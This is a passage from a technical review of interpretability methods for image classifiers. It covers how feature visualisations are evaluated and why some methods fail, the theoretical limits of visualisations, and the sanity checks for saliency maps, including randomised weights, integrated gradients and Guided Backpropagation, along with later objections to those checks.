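For example, if $\alpha = 5$, the strong photograph is closer to the strong references by 0.2 and the weak one is further from them by 0.1, then $p$ is $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, using 5 per cent of the units that people had already rated.

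For single units, the scores correlate with people's results at 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the scores to choose untested units in two networks, 42 of the easiest and 42 of the hardest in each, and people found them easy and hard as predicted. These results support the measure, but the program that computes it only compares how images look, so the test may require little more than spotting a likeness.

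Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest, making it the most readable network by this measure. Most of the case for feature visualisation rests on InceptionV1, and findings about it may not carry over to other networks. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network. The networks differ mainly in their lowest-scoring units, and in those with the widest spread, a distinct group of units scores barely above 0.5. Networks that classify images more accurately tend to have lower averages, with a correlation of roughly −0.5.

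Changes during training may partly explain this. The researchers followed one network from its random starting weights. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret.

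### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The same network scored above chance before training, because many units with random weights respond to colour, which is easy to match. People also score above chance on an untrained network. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, asked participants to match clusters of 24 photographs by whether they strongly or weakly activate a channel. Participants were right 96 per cent of the time for a network trained on labelled images and 68 per cent for an untrained one.

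Damaging a trained network needn't lower its units' scores either. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) deleted so many weights from InceptionV1 that it classified only about 0.1 per cent of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its units could still get high machine scores. They note that a unit that sorts images by colour is predictable even in a useless network. A high score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything useful.

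In the most serious revision, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion that people were passing the human test by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs, people can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To check, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

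In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 gains 23 points and the transformer more than 26. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible from that baseline gives about 57 per cent for both networks. By either calculation, small differences between networks in the older results mean little. The photographs' lead over synthetic images is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed no weakly activating references (73 per cent against 64 with a single reference image).

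Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that people couldn't solve by elimination. Participants either clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected a response or described in writing what triggered the response. The study tested latents of sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and for each latent people saw a synthetic MACO picture, nine photographs and heat maps of where it was active. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size class. Because everyone saw all three kinds of material, the experiment can't isolate what the synthetic picture contributed. People's own impressions were a poor guide, since they felt surest of their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest click score of the six models.

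## Do the pictures show how real images are processed?

The experiments with participants measured what people learn from a picture, but not whether a network processes the picture as it processes a photograph. An image could activate the "cat" output through a path in the network that no photograph of a cat uses, and people might still find it easy to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues devised a test for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Sanity checks had already exposed weaknesses in saliency maps, but until then there was no such check for feature visualisation.

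### Comparing pictures and photographs layer by layer

The test runs two images through InceptionV1, records every activation in a given layer for each, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Geirhos and colleagues did this for three kinds of pair. Two photographs of the same class, say two cats, give $r_{\text{same}}$, the most one can expect of a good picture. A cat and an aeroplane give $r_{\text{diff}}$, the similarity that unrelated photographs have anyway. A photograph of a cat and the visualisation of the "cat" output give $r_{\text{vis}}$. The score for the layer is

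$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the three correlations were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, for instance, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means that the picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more closely than photographs of other classes do.

All the pictures were for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear which photographs belong with it. For a unit in the middle of the network, the researchers would first have had to decide what it detects, and a low score might only have meant that they had got this wrong.

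Comparing every class with every other would have taken about 1,800 years, because InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest of which holds 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues therefore chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and computed a sample of the correlations. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

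The score stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a photograph of a cat has about as much in common with the picture for "cat" as with a photograph of a pizza. The score rises in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The late rise is not very reassuring, because the search pushed up the "cat" output, and the activations just before that output are bound to look somewhat cat-like however they came about. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a mismatch in the earliest layers, where a picture may well differ from a photograph in its edges and colours. But they expected agreement in the middle and later layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects and more complex things. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

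### How much a low score proves

That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports, partly because even a perfect picture might not score 1. Photographs of cats also share sofas and gardens, which synthetic images were meant to leave out. But the photographs share fur and whiskers too, so a picture that contained these in a form the network treats as fur and whiskers should score well above 0.

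The comparison also goes position by position, so an ear in the top left corner of one image doesn't match an ear at the bottom right of another. This affects pairs of photographs as well, and it can bring $r_{\text{same}}$ close to $r_{\text{diff}}$. The score divides by the gap between them, so a small gap magnifies noise. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers at a time. A single layer's score therefore means little, but a long run of low scores is stronger evidence.

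An anonymous reviewer suggested that the pictures might fail simply because they are unusual, so the researchers tested two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy on it. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than the pictures had resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unusualness plays no part, or the pictures are far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

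The second possibility is plausible. The control is also less direct than it looks, because it compares unusual photographs with each other, whereas the original test compares a picture with an ordinary photograph. Two images that are unusual in the same way can still be alike. Borowski and colleagues had already found that the pictures almost always produce activations about ten times as large as those from photographs. A uniform increase wouldn't affect a rank correlation, but activations this large suggest that the search produces images very unlike the network's training data. Stopping the search once the activation matched that of a photograph didn't make the images look more natural, and they showed hardly anything meaningful.

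Even if the pictures' unusualness fully explains why the middle layers respond differently to them, the difference is still real. The more serious limit is the experiment's scope, which covers only the output units of one network and one method of making pictures. It provides no direct evidence about the curve detectors, for which the best evidence came from drawn curves and from the weights.

Passing the test would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, with a unit that detects only the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test because the network would process it like the photographs, but the picture could lead people to think the unit detects cows.

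### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

A better search could conceivably produce pictures that pass. But the other main result of *Don't trust your eyes* is that even a perfect search wouldn't be enough, because knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activation doesn't determine how it responds to all the others.

Take a unit whose activation depends on the brightness $x$ of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the activation $f(x)$ creeps up from 0 to 0.01 at $x = 0.99$ and then shoots up to 1 at $x = 1$. For a second unit, $g(x)$ shoots up from 0 to 0.99 at $x = 0.01$ and then creeps up to 1 at $x = 1$. Both are lowest for black and highest for white, with the same values at both ends, so their visualisations are identical. For a medium grey pixel, however,

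$$f(0.5) = 0.01 \cdot \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 0.005, \qquad g(0.5) = 0.99 + 0.01 \cdot \frac{0.49}{0.99} \approx 0.995$$

The first unit responds to almost nothing except pure white, and the second to almost anything except pure black. Someone who has seen only the visualisations has to make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong by at least 0.495 about one of them. Neither function is exotic. A network with two ReLU units computes $f$ exactly, as $x + 0$ passed through one unit and a steep correction from the other:

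$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{99}\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \left(99 - \tfrac{1}{99}\right)\text{ReLU}(x - 0.99)$$

The theorem generalises this. Write $\Phi(f)$ for everything a perfect visualisation could reveal, namely where $f$ is lowest and highest and its values there. Let $D$ be any rule that turns this information into a prediction for every input, including a person's judgement. One such rule always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and its error is never more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of a given kind, there is a function $f'$ of the same kind with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

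$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

So no rule has a better guarantee than the one that ignores where the peak is. A second theorem covers an easier task, predicting only whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum. That can't be guaranteed either. The results depend on what one already knows about the function:

| What one knows about the function | Can the extremes predict its value? | Can they predict whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
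|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it, even one trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
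| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

There can be exceptions to this "no" if we know more about the function. If it is convex, for example, the guaranteed error might fall from half the range to a quarter. A limit on steepness helps only when it is tight. In the example with one pixel, if the slope could never exceed 1, the function would have to be a straight line and the visualisation would determine it. If the slope could reach 2, the value at $x = 0.5$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The curve detectors' sensitivity to barely visible changes showed that units in trained networks can be steep.

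It may seem odd that even a weighted sum isn't safe. Consider two units that look at two pixels:

$$0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

Both units give their highest output when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their lowest the other way round. If both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The search pushes each pixel to the end of its range however small its weight, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size. This failure depends on the limits on pixel values. If the search instead fixes the overall length of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, and individual pixels can take any value, the input that maximises a weighted sum is proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a constraint could make these functions predictable, but a unit deep in a network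 is not a weighted sum of the pixels.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem proves that a misleading function exists, but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that training could easily learn their counterexamples, because these are simple and belong to large families. They admit that they can't say how often this happens, since that would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on realistic data, which they leave as an open problem.

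Participants in the earlier experiments predicted units' behaviour better than chance from the pictures alone. This is compatible with the theorem, which establishes only that for every unit a person reads correctly, there is a possible unit with the same pictures for which the same reading would be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues argue that an observer can't know in advance which of the two they are looking at. That is true for someone who has only the pictures, but researchers can also test a unit with new inputs, as Cammarata and colleagues did with their drawings, and the theorem doesn't apply to what they learn that way.

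Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem also extends to the photographs that excite a unit most, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten inputs and differ almost everywhere else. Such photographs pass the layer-by-layer test almost by definition, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to synthetic images. It is an argument against drawing conclusions from extreme examples of any kind, which fits the finding that people did much worse when the test photographs were a little less extreme.

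The theory predicts that people should be better at predicting the responses of units that behave more like straight lines, because simple functions are easier to read from their peaks. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by starting the search from photographs and recording how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, less turning at the start went with better human predictions (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). The link weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, because the result appears in only one of the two measures.

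In a short summary of the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend the pictures for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The captioning network that reported absent birds is a good example of this distinction. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) similarly shows pictures for randomly chosen units from several vision models to suggest that different layers represent different things, which motivates a method for combining features from many layers. It also includes pictures from a network with random weights, to check that the patterns come from what the models have learned.

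Auditors have a further reason for caution, because Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's owner can change the pictures at will with little effect on accuracy. In one case, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues also asked anyone who proposes a new kind of feature visualisation to run their layer-by-layer test. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a version of it, with correlations averaged over all layers. Conventional pictures again did badly. The new method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of random noise, and penalises the search for moving away from that photograph's activations $f_\ell$ in an early layer $\ell$:

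$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a(x) - \lambda \, \| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \| \big)$$

The resulting images resembled photographs of the target class even more closely than those photographs resembled each other. This is a clear pass, but much of it is built into the method, which starts with an image that the network processes normally and penalises any departure from that. With $\lambda$ at zero, the images behaved more like conventional pictures. With a very large $\lambda$, they matched photographs in the early layers but less well in the later ones. Intermediate values gave the best results, and there the images did not simply copy the activations of the starting photograph, so the penalty doesn't fully explain the result.

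A picture can pass this kind of test and still be a poor explanation. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", one of the outputs the photograph inhibited most, the search added school-bus features to the animal. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. The researchers therefore mask the image to show only the regions that mattered to the output, so the explanation also depends on a saliency map.

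*Feature Accentuation* also tested people, using photographs that excite a unit for less typical reasons. Participants correctly predicted the unit's response in 58.4 per cent of trials with the new images, 55.9 per cent with strongly activating photographs and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a p-value of 0.021 for the advantage of the new images, which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about five percentage points on each average. In any case, the lead over strongly activating photographs is small.

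*VITAL* adjusts the new image until its activations in several layers have a similar spread of values to those from a set of reference photographs, 50 in most of the experiments, instead of relying on maximisation alone. Its main evaluation doesn't use the layer-by-layer test, but it does check whether ResNet-50, the network used to produce the class pictures, assigns them to the intended class. It did so for 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 29 per cent of MACO's and 21 per cent of those from the older method that adjusts the strengths of waves. A picture can fail this test because a search that raises the score for "Maltese dog" can raise the score for another breed even more.

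The older methods did no better inside the network. For 90 units in ResNet-50, their pictures excited the unit less, on average, than its 50 best photographs did. Borowski and colleagues found the opposite in InceptionV1. *VITAL* ran the older method with MACO's settings, so both the settings and the choice of network may contribute to the difference. Either way, a picture that excites a unit less than photographs do is not the peak that the theorem assumes a perfect search would find.

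VITAL would probably do well on the layer-by-layer test, because it directly optimises for activations like those of photographs. But a good score would partly reflect the choice of reference photographs. If every reference photograph of a cow includes grass, matching their activations may add grass to the picture. For units inside the network, VITAL tries to limit this by weighting activations according to their estimated relevance to the target unit. It estimates that relevance with a method from the saliency family.

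The most recent proposals use image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion draw an image that excites the chosen unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that many features inside a vision model are hard to put into words, and so hard to express in a prompt. They also give a reason why maximisation leads to strange images. In a space with very many dimensions, the single most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 150,000 tosses is all heads, but a real sequence will contain about 76,500 heads.

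Their alternative is to draw samples from a distribution that favours high activation without insisting on the maximum:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the generator assigns to the image, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. If $\beta = 1$, an image with an activation of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally probable image with an activation of 0. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 100 latents from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on the vision model DINOv3. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

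Those ratings measure plausibility. The main experiments match activation levels across methods, but they don't compare activations in the intermediate layers. A generator also makes the cows-on-grass problem harder to notice, because it can add a convincing cow for a unit that needs only the grass. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* acknowledged in 2023 that realistic images need not explain a network, and that exposing a faulty cue may require an image that looks unnatural. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, by staying close to natural images, may miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

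## Saliency maps on a network with scrambled weights

Saliency maps went through a sanity check five years before feature visualisation did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and tested whether the network's saliency maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned. By 2018 there were many ways to compute a saliency map, and their results on this test differed widely.

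### How the maps are computed

The oldest map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ that Simonyan and colleagues used, where $S(x)$ is the score of one class for the image $x$. To get closer to what each pixel contributes, one can multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, each product is exactly that pixel's contribution. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4 adds 2 to the score.

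Both maps miss an input's contribution where the score has levelled off. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients fix this by comparing the input with a baseline input $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two:

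$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(x_t\big)\, dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the score, and $x_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline input to the image.

In the example, with a baseline input of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. With many pixels, the scores always add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives one of the requirements behind the method: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement at $x = 2$ because it is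 0 there.

Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look like static. SmoothGrad reduces the static by adding random noise $g_i$ to the image, computing a map $E$ each time and averaging the results:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x+g_1) + E(x+g_2) + \dots + E(x+g_N)}{N}$$

Guided Backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by changing the calculation of the gradient itself. A program normally computes the gradient backwards, from the class score down to the pixels. At each ReLU unit, a number $R$ arrives from the layer above, and the unit passes it down if its activation $a$ on this image was positive. Otherwise it passes down zero. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition, that $R$ itself must be positive:

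$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\; R$$

If an active unit receives a value of −2 from the layer above, ordinary backpropagation passes down −2 and Guided Backpropagation passes down 0. Zeiler and Fergus's older DeconvNet method also blocks negative values, but it ignores whether the unit was active, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Guided Backpropagation produces a sharp map without static, but the map is no longer the gradient of the class score.

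Grad-CAM doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, meaning the last one made of channels. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions to see how much each channel matters to the class, and then adds up the channels with those weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

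A Grad-CAM map is coarse because the convolutional layer it is computed from has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying this map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main test on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1 that also classifies ImageNet photographs. They randomised the network's weights block by block, starting with the layer that computes the class scores. After 17 steps, none of the learned weights remained. At each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

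One of the photographs showed a junco, a small songbird. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but its Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Randomising single layers gave much the same result.

The team took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one image. They then did the same with a network of the same design but completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who saw only the second could not have told that the network's weights were random.

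With integrated gradients and the gradient times the input, the outline of the junco was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks, but positive and negative scores had become scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high if the team ignored the signs of the scores. Many displays show only the size of the scores, so a trained network and a partly random one look alike on them.

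The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to their originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps did. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM among the methods that passed.

In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

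The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients preserved the digit's shape, though many of the scores changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

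The plain gradient, the oldest and simplest gradient-based method, passed the test, but these results are often retold as if every saliency map had failed. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures doesn't distinguish between the methods. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, write that Adebayo and colleagues found most gradient-based methods insensitive to the weights and so declared such methods inadequate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* limits its conclusion to "some" methods and is intended as encouragement for better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) is closer to the original, reporting that only two of the tested methods fully passed. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep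 Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), may have contributed to the confusion because its title makes the claim about the whole category.

### Why the outline survives

For integrated gradients, the outline comes from the first factor in the formula, $(x - \bar{x})$. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to get large scores. Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The structure of the image dominated the results, especially for images that were mostly black.

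Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper and traced the high correlations to the same cause. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and in both maps these pixels tie for last place. If a share $p$ of the pixels is black, tied pixels share their average rank, and the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute scores comes to about

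$$r = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This similarity measure is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 per cent are, so two maps can score as almost identical when they share only a black background.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Even that comes from the multiplication, since an image multiplied by two sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42 on average. When they restored the signs, the correlation was 0. As they randomised the network, its output for the original label fell, so the scores for that label added up to less and less. The usual display hides this drop because it stretches every map to the full range of brightness. Integrated gradients therefore depend on the weights much more than the usual display shows. Sundararajan and Taly caution that this doesn't prove the maps trustworthy, and that nobody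 yet knows how viewers interpret the differences.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed the explanation by leaving out the factor $(x - \bar{x})$. On an Inception network, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was roughly half what it was with the factor included. With text, the maps changed as soon as randomisation began, even with the factor included. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers, so positive and negative scores largely cancel out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps with and without the factor to see how much of the map comes from the input.

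Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so its insensitivity needs a different explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found one by analysing a small network with random weights. Consider a patch $y$ of the image and a large number of random filters $w$ in the first layer. A filter fires on the patch only if $w \cdot y > 0$, which means that it happens to point roughly the same way as the patch. Averaging the filters that fired cancels their random differences and leaves only the direction of the patch:

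$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w \cdot y > 0\,] = c\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. A saliency map is the sum of the filters that fired, each multiplied by the value passed back from the layer above. In a random network these values are negative as often as positive, so in the plain gradient the filters cancel and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative values to zero, so the filters add up and each patch of the image reappears in its original position.

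Nie and colleagues prove that in a network with random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image itself, whichever class the map is for. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions, so patches that match none of them drop out and the method restores only part of the image. That part can look like a sensible choice of what to highlight even when it hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues gave the classifier VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat, Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map for "tabby" as for randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient maps differed greatly from class to class.

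Some related methods lose track of the class for another reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each lower layer in turn. Some versions use only non-negative weights for this, so each step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same one. A small example shows how fast this can happen:

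$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.504 & 0.496 \\ 0.496 & 0.504 \end{pmatrix}$$

After three layers, it makes almost no difference whether all the relevance started at the first unit or the second. The map then depends mainly on the lowest layers, so randomising the top ones barely affects it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that Guided Backpropagation doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. It proposes a broader explanation for both kinds of method, based on how closely the maps align with the input.

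### Maps that resemble edge detectors

An edge detector is a simple program that traces an image's outlines by marking sharp changes in brightness, without any training or model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed the tests. Multiplying a photograph by the edge detector's output also produced an image that looked much like those maps.

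Part of the likeness comes from how image networks are built. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that moves one 3 by 3 filter across an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Nine positions of the filter include each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel depends only on which of the nine make the filter fire. In a uniform area, the filter fires at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel has the same gradient, either the sum of the filter's weights or zero. Near an edge, the filter fires at some positions and not others, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up on the map. This happens even with random weights and the plain gradient, although the effect may differ in deep networks.

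Since objects have edges, an edge map of a bird highlights the bird. Someone who expects the network to use the bird will find the map convincing, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias. Simonyan and colleagues found that their saliency maps helped locate objects in photographs, but this is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the network if an untrained program can also highlight the objects.

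### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. If a digit is the only thing in an image, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps will then be alike even if the saliency method is faithful. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single object in the middle, might have the same problem.

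They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify what had been added, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that mattered in each case, and the maps from random networks looked different.

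This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues' strongest statements suggest. It also fits the finding that a trained network restores only part of the image. But the evidence consists of example maps from tasks designed to have an obvious answer. With an ordinary photograph of one bird, a user still can't tell whether Guided Backpropagation highlights the bird because the network relied on it or because the method restores outlines. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can tell good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass when the task is suitable.

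Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, take issue with how the test measures similarity. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM of a patch includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor nearly vanishes. A "method" that ignored the network and drew new static every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be noise. The same effect may explain why Grad-CAM, with its smooth, coarse maps, did badly on SSIM.

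Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, random or not, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a unit above. If the large group's contribution is positive, the chance that the small group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers, a signal can bypass the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000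 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful map should hardly change.

The objection about order does not apply when the entire network is random, because no trained layer is left to preserve anything. Even then, Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same for both the junco and the X-ray image. The bias towards noise explains why gradients do well on the test, but not why another method's maps fail to change. The objections do undermine rankings, because a method whose maps change by 80 per cent may simply be noisier than one whose maps change by 60.

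Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients. By this measure, a method that had failed the sanity check was more faithful than one that had passed.

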